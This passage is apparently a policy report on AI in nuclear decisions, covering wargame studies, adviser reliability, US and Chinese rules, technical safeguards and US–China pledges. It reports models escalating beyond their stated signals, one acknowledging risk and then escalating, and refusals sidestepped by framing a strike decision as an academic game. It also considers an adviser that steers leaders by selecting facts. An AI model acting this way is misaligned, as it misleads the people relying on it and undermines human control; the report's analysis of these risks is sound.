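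The researchers also found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A government therefore could not rely on refusals to keep models out of nuclear planning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

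### AI as a check on people

People also make serious mistakes without AI, and software could catch some of them. A program could have detected that the Minab record was older than the available satellite images and flagged the building for a closer look. It could run this check on every target on a list without tiring. In the ship case, a second system might have looked for innocent explanations of the cargo before the analyst sent the report.

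Whether adding software to human review makes decisions safer depends on how the reviewers respond to it. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers working alone catch 60 percent of wrong targets, so 40 of every 100 get through. With software helping, they relax and catch only 20 percent. Assume also that the software and the reviewers make independent mistakes. If the software catches 80 percent of the wrong targets, 16 of every 100 get past both. If it catches 30 percent, 56 get through, which is more than with no software. The software has to catch more than half of the wrong targets to improve on reviewers working alone.

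If an AI checks a reviewer's work using the same outdated database, it may repeat the reviewer's mistakes and add almost nothing. AI is therefore best used to bring in evidence the reviewer did not have.

AI could also give a leader more options. Besides speeding up strike planning, an AI adviser could draft a message to the rival or work out the consequences of waiting. Payne's models never chose a concession, but a model might still list an option it wouldn't choose, and a president could require every list to include restraint.

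A model might also help a leader understand how the other side sees the crisis. In one of Payne's games, Claude identified the risk that both countries were mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it de-escalated. In another, it identified a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway. A leader could benefit from such analysis without accepting the model's recommendation.

The case for AI assistance is most convincing where someone can check the AI's answer against the real world, as with an old target record or a cargo list. It is weaker for a question such as whether a rival intends to attack, because there may be no way to check the answer until it is too late.

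### An adviser more capable than its user

In the Minab and ship cases, a person with better information could have found the error. It would be harder for a leader to find an error in the advice of an AI that understood the situation much better than they did. The leader might be unable to repeat the AI's analysis or judge its reasons, and would have to decide how much to trust it.

Suppose a president and an adviser each answer a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. The adviser is right 99 percent of the time and the president 80 percent, and their errors are independent. The adviser is then right and the president wrong in 19.8 percent of cases (0.99 × 0.20), while the reverse happens in 0.8 percent (0.01 × 0.80). When they disagree, the adviser is therefore right about 96 percent of the time. A president who only wanted to be right as often as possible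 should almost always defer to the adviser, and the final human decision would add very little.

This reasoning depends on the adviser being as reliable in a real crisis as it was before, and Payne's results give some reason to doubt that. Claude's actions matched its public signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. At medium and high levels, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled. This shows that a model that behaves reliably when little is at stake may not do so when the stakes rise. It is not evidence that Claude would deceive a leader it was advising, because it was misleading an opponent in a game.

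The adviser must also pursue the leader's aims. An adviser with other aims could use its greater ability to argue persuasively for the wrong action or to select the facts the leader sees. Asking it about its doubts might not help much. In one game, Claude acknowledged that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

A president could still reasonably refuse advice that is probably right. A launch on a false warning cannot be undone, but a president who wrongly waits may still be able to retaliate with submarines. If a mistaken launch would be ten times as bad as a mistaken delay, the president should launch only if the chance of a real attack is above about 91 percent (10 ÷ 11). If it would be 100 times as bad, the chance must be above about 99 percent (100 ÷ 101). The 96 percent in the adviser example would meet the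 first standard but not the second.

How much worse a mistaken launch would be is partly a moral and political question, and an adviser does not gain the authority to answer it by being better at predicting attacks. Someone could program the president's answer into the system beforehand, but the president might answer differently once the crisis had begun. If a person makes the final decision, that person can still reconsider the answer, but needs an honest estimate of the chance of attack.

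## National rules and technical safeguards that keep humans in charge

American rules on AI in nuclear decisions mostly protect the last step, when people carry out the president's order. They do much less to protect the earlier steps, which produce the warnings and options that lead to the order. Most of the bills now before Congress have the same gap, and so do China's published positions.

### What the current American texts cover

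The broadest American commitment is in the Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy that the Biden administration published in October 2022. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Those actions include giving the president warnings and lists of options, so letting software send a warning that no officer had approved would break the commitment. An officer could still formally satisfy it by glancing at the warning for ten seconds and passing it on. The review is also only policy, so a later president can drop it without asking Congress.

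Congress wrote a narrower principle into the defence act for fiscal 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy covers the working of the weapons, the checks that a message comes from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human actions, meaning deliberate steps such as turning a key. A system that launched unless somebody stopped it would conflict with this policy.

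Section 1638 doesn't clearly cover AI-written warnings or lists of options, because these reach the president before there is any decision to carry out. The section's opening paragraph supports using AI in early-warning networks and planning, provided the military takes care that the tools do not expose strategic forces to compromise. The section sets no penalty and creates no procedure for checking whether the Pentagon follows it.

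Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person could meet this standard without approving every shot, by assessing the surroundings and deploying a weapon that then operates by itself, according to a Congressional Research Service analyst cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Senior officials normally review such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. When the Pentagon rewrote the directive in 2023, experts told Breaking Defense that the new version clarified the process without adding major new limits.

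The directive would not normally apply to a program that writes warnings, because such a program does not attack anything. Its application to software that picks targets is less clear. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions but would keep their basic structure.

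The Pentagon is rewriting the directive. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The work was still going on after UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in early September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report. At those talks, American and Russian negotiators got a draft rule removed that would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The American position may hint at what the new directive will say, but a government can resist an international rule and still keep a similar one at home.

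### The bills in Congress

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) would forbid the Pentagon to use AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", in the words of the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. It would also restrict domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act* justifies the nuclear ban by arguing that only the commander in chief should decide to launch. But the ban concerns only execution, so it would not cover a system that advised the president to launch and gave persuasive reasons.

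The bill's waiver does not apply to the nuclear ban. It lets the secretary of defense grant a particular autonomous weapon a renewable exemption of up to a year if extraordinary national security circumstances require it and the weapon makes errors no more often than trained people do under the same conditions. A weakness of that standard is that a machine with the same error rate as a human operator will make 100 times as many errors if it makes 100 times as many decisions.

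Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) goes further and would bar AI from selecting nuclear targets as well as from executing a launch. The target ban could cover an AI-written list of options if the software chose what to hit, but probably not if it only compared plans that people had written.

The bill also creates a category of "high-consequence" uses, which a very senior official would have to approve in writing after testing and legal review. The definition mentions nuclear command and control, and decision support in urgent operations. But the list of uses that the secretary must put in this category omits early warning, so an AI that wrote nuclear warnings might be covered only if the secretary chose to include it. The bill is also slightly inconsistent, because the list includes AI for selecting nuclear targets, which another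 section forbids.

For approved uses, Gillibrand's bill comes closer than the other texts to requiring effective control. The responsible person must know how the system fails, have the information to understand its main outputs, and have the authority and "practical ability" to override it. These requirements cover information, understanding and power, three of the four conditions for control, but the bill sets no minimum time for a decision. It also requires access to the information only "to the extent technically feasible", which could exempt the models that people find hardest to understand.

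The proposal closest to becoming law is in the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. The wording could bar the president from even consulting an AI about whether to launch, or it could bar only letting AI make the decision. The second reading seems more likely, because the draft otherwise urges the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as possible.

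Most of the committee's AI text follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts taken from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The text would require that people be able to supervise the systems it covers, intervene, and take manual control if something fails. The systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A new database of failures and near misses could help investigators find patterns after an episode like the false report about the Chinese ship. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

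The committee reported its draft on 15 June as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two texts in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. As Basumallik and colleagues describe it, an earlier House draft was looser on autonomous weapons. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force.

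Congress had not settled a joint version by 1 December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers were still trying to attach limits on chip exports to China. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to resolve the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, and the two parties disagree sharply about spending. So neither the nuclear launch ban nor the stand-alone bills are law, and any bill still unpassed when the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse. Reed, whose bill supplied most of the committee's text, is in line to chair the committee next Congress, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so he would be well placed to try again.

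The table compares how far each text would reach. Several entries depend on how officials or courts would interpret the wording.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | AI-written warning | AI-written options | Launch by AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy statement | A person must be in the loop | A person must be in the loop | Ruled out |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Law, but only a policy statement | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered | Contrary to the policy |
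| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Under revision | Not normally covered | Possibly covered if part of a weapon system | Probably subject to review |
| Senate committee text, fiscal 2027 | Under negotiation | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Banned |
| AI Guardrails Act | Bill | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Gillibrand's bill | Bill | Extra checks if the secretary designates it | Banned if AI selects the targets | Banned |

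Congress has also passed general rules on military AI, but they might not cover an AI system that advises on nuclear decisions. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A tool built for the president and a few dozen officers could have fewer users than that, even though its mistakes could matter more than those of any other system. The act also set up a committee of senior officials to prepare for AGI. The committee's report to Congress, due on 31 January 2027, must include guardrails that "maintain appropriate human decision-making".

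### The Pentagon's push for speed and its dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's AI strategy emphasises speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January 2026 memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend. Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that under the strategy, officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and a new Barrier Removal Board is to clear obstacles to adoption. He thinks the Pentagon may therefore apply the safety rules in the fiscal 2026 act less strictly than Congress intended.

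A serious argument for haste is that if China fields better AI first, American commanders could face an opponent who sees and acts faster, and that slow adoption can also lead to casualties. This argument is much more persuasive for drones or logistics than for nuclear advice, where a wrong launch could do more harm than any delay in adopting software. The published passages of the strategy don't distinguish between these uses. Hegseth continued the push on 30 September by announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will supply autonomous and robotic systems to the whole military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

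The strategy also directed the Pentagon to seek contracts that allow "any lawful use" of the AI it buys. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon answered that it did not plan to do either, and that a supplier should not decide how the military lawfully uses a product. At the end of February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Basumallik and colleagues note that Directive 3000.09 featured prominently in the dispute because it was the main existing rule on fully autonomous weapons.

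Neither of Anthropic's exceptions covered advice on nuclear use. A model could have summarised warnings or compared strike options for a president without breaching either. This gap matters because a Pentagon memo hinted that the military was already using Claude in nuclear work.

The dispute also shows the limits of leaving such rules to suppliers. A developer may know better than anyone how its model fails, and a contract can take effect much sooner than a law. But voters did not choose the company, and they usually cannot read the contract. The government can also switch to a competitor, which NSPM-11 makes easier by ordering the Pentagon to adopt advanced models quickly from several suppliers. Slotkin's bill would put restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so changing suppliers could not remove them.

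### China's published positions and military writing

China has published much less about how its own forces may use AI. Its main statements are papers for UN talks on weapons. A 2021 position paper on military AI says people must control the relevant weapon systems and be able to suspend them at any time. A 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and describes the unacceptable ones as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in whom they kill, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, hardly any would qualify, because almost any designer would include a way to stop it.

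Like Directive 3000.09, these papers are about weapons. They don't state whether a person must check an AI-generated warning before it reaches the Central Military Commission, or who would check it. China's no-first-use pledge limits when its leaders may order a nuclear strike, but it would not help them find out that a report of an attack was false.

Chinese military writers expect AI to speed up command in the coming form of war, which they call "intelligentised". But *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The Chinese experts whom Richter and Tom studied were more hopeful about AI in nuclear warning. These writers do not set policy, and an officer who publishes an article may be arguing against what the military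 does. Still, Chinese experts discuss the reliability of AI as a practical military problem, which could give American officials something specific to ask about.

### Two-person rules and weapon locks

Technical safeguards can work even if a rule is vague, because they make some actions physically difficult. Under a two-person rule, nobody can handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. Both officers in an American missile crew must act, so one who has gone mad or believes a forged message cannot complete the crew's part of a launch. This gives each officer some power to refuse, although other crews can still fire the missiles.

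The rule does not apply to the president, who decides alone. Some critics of sole authority would require a second official to agree, at least when no attack is under way. That official could block the president's decision, but an enemy would have two people to kill or cut off, and the two might disagree while time ran out.

A second reader of AI-produced intelligence helps only if that person works independently. One officer could read the AI summary and the other only the original records, and their command could hold back the report until they agreed. This protects the quality of the information, but it requires trained staff, who are already scarce, and adds some minutes to the process.

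A weapon lock, which American engineers call a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. It protects the leader's power to refuse, because doing nothing leaves the weapon locked. An AI system that produced a convincing launch order but lacked the codes could not arm the weapon. The right code works whatever the reason for entering it, so the lock doesn't help if a false warning has convinced the president to launch. Its main drawback is that it might block a valid order. If leaders hand out the codes early in a crisis to avoid this, they lose much of the protection when they need it most.

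### Evidence a leader can check

Requiring independent sensors to agree protects the information behind a decision. Suppose each of two sensors detects 99 percent of real attacks and mistakes one harmless signal in 1,000 for an attack, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, one harmless signal in a million causes a false alarm, but the pair misses about 2 percent of attacks (1 − 0.99²), twice as many as either sensor alone. If a third identical sensor is added and any two must agree, the system misses about 0.03 percent of attacks and raises about three false alarms per million harmless signals.

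A third sensor costs money, and waiting for the sensors to agree takes time. American radar detects an ICBM from Russia only about ten minutes after launch, so a president who insisted on radar confirmation would use up a third of the missile's flight time. If AI merges the readings into one estimate, officers can preserve the independent check by displaying each sensor's reading beside it, so that any disagreement stays visible.

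Labels on AI-made intelligence mainly help readers understand what the AI contributed. A commander reading the report about the Chinese ship would have learned little from a notice saying only that AI had helped, because AI might only have corrected the spelling. A useful label would distinguish translation and formatting from conclusions the AI drew, and would link each conclusion to its supporting record. It would also have to stay attached when someone copied the finding into another document.

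Labels are easy to add, but readers may ignore them once nearly every report carries one. Analysts may also leave a label off if they fear it will discredit their work. The records of data and logic that the Senate committee wants could help inspectors catch such omissions later, but a president in a crisis would have to rely on the analyst's honesty.

### Keeping AI off the launch channel

Engineers can separate AI from the network that carries launch orders to the forces. The AI system could receive sensor data and show its advice on a screen, but no connection would let it send a message to the missile crews. An officer would have to write the order on a different system, using codes that the AI never receives. One-way hardware, which lets data flow out of the launch network but not into it, could enforce the separation better than a software setting that someone might change.

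Completely separating AI from the launch network protects the power to refuse, because no launch can happen if the president stays silent. It also fits Section 1638's focus on messages from the command authorities, and an inspector could check it more easily than a promise of "appropriate" judgment. However, having an officer copy an order by hand takes time, and the officer might make a mistake. Complete separation would also rule out AI tools that look for intruders on the launch network, although Section 1638 lists the security of strategic communications among the benefits of AI.

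Keeping AI separate from the launch channel does not prevent a president from believing a false AI warning and sending a valid launch order. AI could also affect the channel indirectly if programmers use it to write the channel's software, so engineers would have to review that code as well.

### Forces that can wait

A country can give its leaders more time to decide by changing how it keeps its forces, whereas the safeguards above either use up time or leave it unchanged. The United States could plan to ride out an attack and retaliate with submarines. It could also take some missiles off high alert by making them slower to fire. China has long gone further by storing most warheads apart from their missiles, but it is reportedly interested in launch on warning, which would give up some of that time.

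A president who could safely wait for an attack to land would gain far more time than AI could save. Using AI to halve a four-minute assessment would add two minutes, while waiting could allow hours for the decision and let people check the warning against what actually happened. The extra time would also make the other conditions easier to meet, since advisers could look for outside information and question the AI's reasoning.

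If a country waits until after an attack to retaliate, most of its silo-based missiles might be destroyed, and it would have to depend on submarines and on communications that survived. A rival who doubted those communications might be more tempted to strike. Taking missiles off high alert also carries a risk, because putting them back on alert in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. A country could reduce that risk by keeping them off alert throughout the crisis, but only if its leaders trusted the submarines enough to do without those missiles.

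## What the United States and China have pledged about human control

A government can adopt most of the safeguards above on its own, but its rivals would still want to know whether it had. American and Chinese leaders have discussed human control at three meetings since 2024. Only the first, in Lima, produced a commitment that both governments published. That commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warnings and options that lead to the decision.

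### From Geneva to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and authorised their officials to continue the discussions. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegation quickly turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

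Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The United States was ahead in AI and was already restricting the chips China needed to catch up, so a shared limit on advanced AI could have made the American lead permanent. Sullivan thought the Chinese also found talk of losing control of AI abstract, because they were more interested in using AI across their economy.

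American officials also worry that negotiating with China could be a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. According to the Los Angeles Times, Beijing repeatedly pleaded in earlier negotiations that it was behind and won concessions that Washington later regretted.

The Lima talks probably succeeded because they required much less of China. Keeping a person in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons does not limit chips or AI models. Xi is also unlikely to want software to take over a decision that belongs to the commission he chairs. For the United States, the commitment repeated part of its 2022 policy. The failure in Geneva had shown that broad talks on AI risk would stall, but the two sides could agree on the nuclear decision without giving anything up.

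Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China confirmed this almost immediately in Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its own website. The Xinhua report has nearly the same wording and adds "instead of AI". In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said the two countries had never made such a statement before.

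The American readout has weaker language on other military uses of AI. The leaders stressed only the need to consider the risks and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner", a description that a government could apply to almost any programme.

The Lima commitment is narrower than some descriptions suggest. The Los Angeles Times wrote that both sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but neither government promised that. Nuclear command and control includes software that merges satellite readings or drafts strike options, and a state could use AI in that software and still keep the commitment if a person made the decision. The 2022 American policy goes further because it also covers such software.

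### Washington and Shenzhen

Xi raised human control again at the White House on 24 September 2026, telling Trump that "AI must be kept under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The ministry presented this as Xi's own view and did not claim that Trump had agreed. *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (PTI, 2026) reports that, according to China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, the two leaders agreed to use their existing dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

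Trump was more interested in keeping the American lead. He told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments jointly announced a channel for AI incidents, but it does not commit either of them to keeping a person in charge of anything.

Xi's sentence covers all AI, but it commits China to less than the Lima commitment does because it names no particular decision. He may also have meant that people should control an AI system, in the sense that it does what they built it to do, rather than control each strike. A system that launched missiles automatically, as its designers intended, would be under human control in this sense even though no person had decided on the launch.

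The American account of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in an interview the following day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI stands for "super intelligence", which has been the Trump administration's term for AI since September and does not by itself mean AI above human level. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

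China has not confirmed this in writing. The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which took its account from China's Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is close to what he had said in Washington, and it does not mention military action. According to The Korea Times, Trump told NBC only that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.

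Bessent may have accurately described something the leaders said in private. But the Chinese government never published the agreement, so a Chinese official could later disown it. An American official could not easily prove the leaders had agreed without releasing a record of the conversation.

| Statement | Who published it | Confirmed by the other side? | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
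| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments | Yes, in nearly the same words | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warnings, options, conventional strikes |
| Washington, September 2026 | China | No, and China did not claim that Trump agreed | AI in general | Any particular decision |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, in an interview | Not in writing | "Major military actions" | Smaller actions, and probably warnings and analysis |

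### How the wordings apply to hard cases

Software that launches unless the president cancels the order in time appears to break the Lima commitment. It is less clear whether the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would break it, because a government could claim that the president made the decision in advance. The published wording doesn't settle whether the decision must come after the warning.

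An AI system that wrongly reports an attack is a harder problem for the Lima commitment. If the president believes the report and orders a launch, a human has still made the decision, so neither government has broken the commitment. China could also comply with the Lima wording while building the fast "early warning counterstrike" that the Pentagon describes, with AI assessing the warning and Xi approving the launch within minutes.

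Bessent's version depends on what counts as "major" and as "involved". In the same interview he gave a third wording, that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". If the American air campaign against Iran counts as one operation, a single approval at the start would be enough, and software could then choose each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day. If each strike counts as its own operation, a person would have to be involved in every major one, but many of the 1,000 might be too small to qualify.

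"Involved" is also weaker than "in control". People were involved at every stage when the false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, so the preparations would have satisfied Bessent's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that limits need to define clearly which decisions remain with humans. Without such limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also wants analysts to develop concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war.

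### Declarations with other countries

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It is better documented than Bessent's agreement. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries all published similar versions, which differ mainly in the order of the leaders' names. The declaration's four points, summarised in HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*, concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies, immunity for state officials and nuclear war, but not AI.

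The declaration repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Ronald Reagan used in 1984 and the United States and the Soviet Union jointly adopted the next year. The leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had already repeated it in 2022, when they also reaffirmed that they did not aim their nuclear weapons at one another. Putin said after the Shenzhen meeting that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

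At a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration calling for human control of the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. China did not sign. Neither country signed the successor declaration at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. China declined to sign in Seoul only two months before the Lima statement, which suggests that Beijing objected to the wider text or the forum more than to a human making the nuclear decision.

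In a separate resolution on 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It noted the Lima affirmation and encouraged other states to make similar affirmations. Such resolutions express the majority's view but do not bind nuclear-armed states.

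The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, France and Britain among the nine opponents. China is not on that list, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. An earlier vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee was similar, at 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

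A country could vote against the resolution and still support human control. France and Britain voted no, even though the text cites their long-standing policy of keeping people in control of everything critical to informing and carrying out a decision. They may have objected to other states making demands about their command systems. Their votes show that governments willing to make such a pledge themselves may reject one that others have written.

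The United States also hardened its position on military AI in general, supporting a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposing a similar one in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US explanation that the 2025 text could lead towards "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, and China neither opposed it nor abstained.

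That resolution led to discussions in Geneva in 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain* (2026), many participants insisted that people must make decisions about using nuclear weapons, and proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary measures. Most of the discussion was about conventional war. The nuclear resolution also put its subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following session, which opened in September 2026.

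### What an inspector would need to see

None of these statements includes a way to check whether a government keeps its word. To verify the Lima commitment, an inspector would first have to trace every route by which a launch order could reach the weapons and confirm that each one begins with a person's decision. Watching the normal route would not be enough, because a state might also have a reserve system for use after an attack, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. The inspector would need some assurance that no such system existed.

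The inspector would then need to examine the software. Engineers can compute a short digital fingerprint of a program, which changes if anyone alters the code, and compare it with the fingerprint of an approved version. But after the inspector left, the state could install a different version or change a setting to let the same program act without human approval. If the program contains a neural network, even an inspector with the complete code and all the network's internal numbers could not reliably predict how it would behave in a crisis that nobody had tested.

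Effective control would be even harder to check, because some of the evidence is about how people behave. An inspector might want exercise records showing how long officers took to review an AI's warnings and how often they rejected them. If the officers accepted every warning, the system might be very accurate, or they might have stopped checking. The inspector could find out which by having false warnings inserted into an exercise and counting how many the officers caught, but the results would also show a rival how to deceive them.

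Counting weapons is much simpler than verifying command software. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a chosen missile. A missile can't be rewritten after the inspectors leave, as software can, and counting its warheads does not show how to defeat it. With command software, the details that would prove compliance are often the ones an enemy would most want.

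States keep those details secret for good reasons. If a rival knew how the software recognises an attack, it could learn to hide a real attack or fake one. It could use a list of the people who may give orders after the leader's death to choose targets. Access to the network could reveal weaknesses that hackers might use to block a valid order. An inspection that exposed any of these could make a first strike more tempting, which would defeat the purpose of the pledge.

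Decades after the Soviet Union collapsed, writers with access to interviews and documents still disagree about whether its Perimeter system was ever fully automatic. An American inspector of a working Chinese system, or a Chinese inspector of an American one, would almost certainly learn less than these writers have.

### What a state could show without inspections

A more detailed public declaration would be the easiest improvement. The General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that their AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry them out. China could say whether a person must confirm an AI warning before it reaches the Central Military Commission. The United States could say whether its 2022 policy is still in force.

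A precise declaration is easier to disprove than a vague one, though neither shows that a government is telling the truth. If China declared that its officers always check an AI warning against a second sensor, a training manual or an intercepted exercise might reveal that they do not. A statement that AI must remain under human control is too vague to disprove this way. Each state would depend on its own spies, satellites and other intelligence tools for this evidence.

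Talks about military doctrine could show whether the two governments mean the same thing by "human control". American and Chinese officers could discuss what a commander should do if the software reports an attack but the radar shows nothing, or whether a leader may approve a response before an attack has happened. They would not need to reveal any code or sensor data. Officers could give rehearsed answers, but even those could show a disagreement, for example over whether advance approval counts as human control.

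In a demonstration, a state could invite foreign officers to a mock command post, feed the software a simulated attack and let them watch it wait for a person. This would show that the state can build a system that waits, but not that it uses that system or always runs it in the same mode.

A demonstration is persuasive only to the extent that a cheating state would find it hard to fake. Suppose an American analyst is 80 percent confident that China keeps a person in charge. If China were secretly using an automatic system and could fake the demonstration nine times in ten, a successful demonstration should raise the analyst's confidence only to about 82 percent (0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90)). If it could do so only three times in ten, confidence should rise to about 93 percent. Letting the visitors choose the scenario without notice would make faking harder but reveal more about the system.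 These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how often a cheating state would succeed.

### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth having

A pledge can work without inspections if the states that make it already want to keep it. Most leaders would be reluctant to let a machine start a nuclear war for them, and a state gains little by secretly handing the decision to software while its leader is alive and has time to make it. States are therefore much less tempted to cheat on the Lima pledge than to hide extra missiles. The temptation grows if leaders fear that they will be killed or cut off before they can respond.

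A pledge also makes it harder for a government to use an automated system as a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz found that automated threats are sometimes more credible, but a government gains that credibility only if it tells its rival about the system, which would mean openly breaking its promise. A secret system could not deter a rival beforehand, though it could still ensure retaliation after the leaders were dead.

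Officials can also use a pledge within their own government. An American officer who opposed an automatic launch mode could cite the president's commitment, and a Chinese officer could cite Xi's words, which probably carry even more weight in a system where he commands the armed forces. The Lima pledge also helped diplomacy. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI after the failure in Geneva.

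One argument against such pledges is that they could falsely reassure leaders. If American leaders believed that the Lima pledge had dealt with AI in nuclear decisions, they might pay less attention to Chinese warning software, which it does not cover. Chinese leaders could make the same mistake about American software. A vague pledge also lets governments claim progress without doing the harder work. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the three-power statement on nuclear war "positive" but told The Korea Times that "we need much more than rhetoric".

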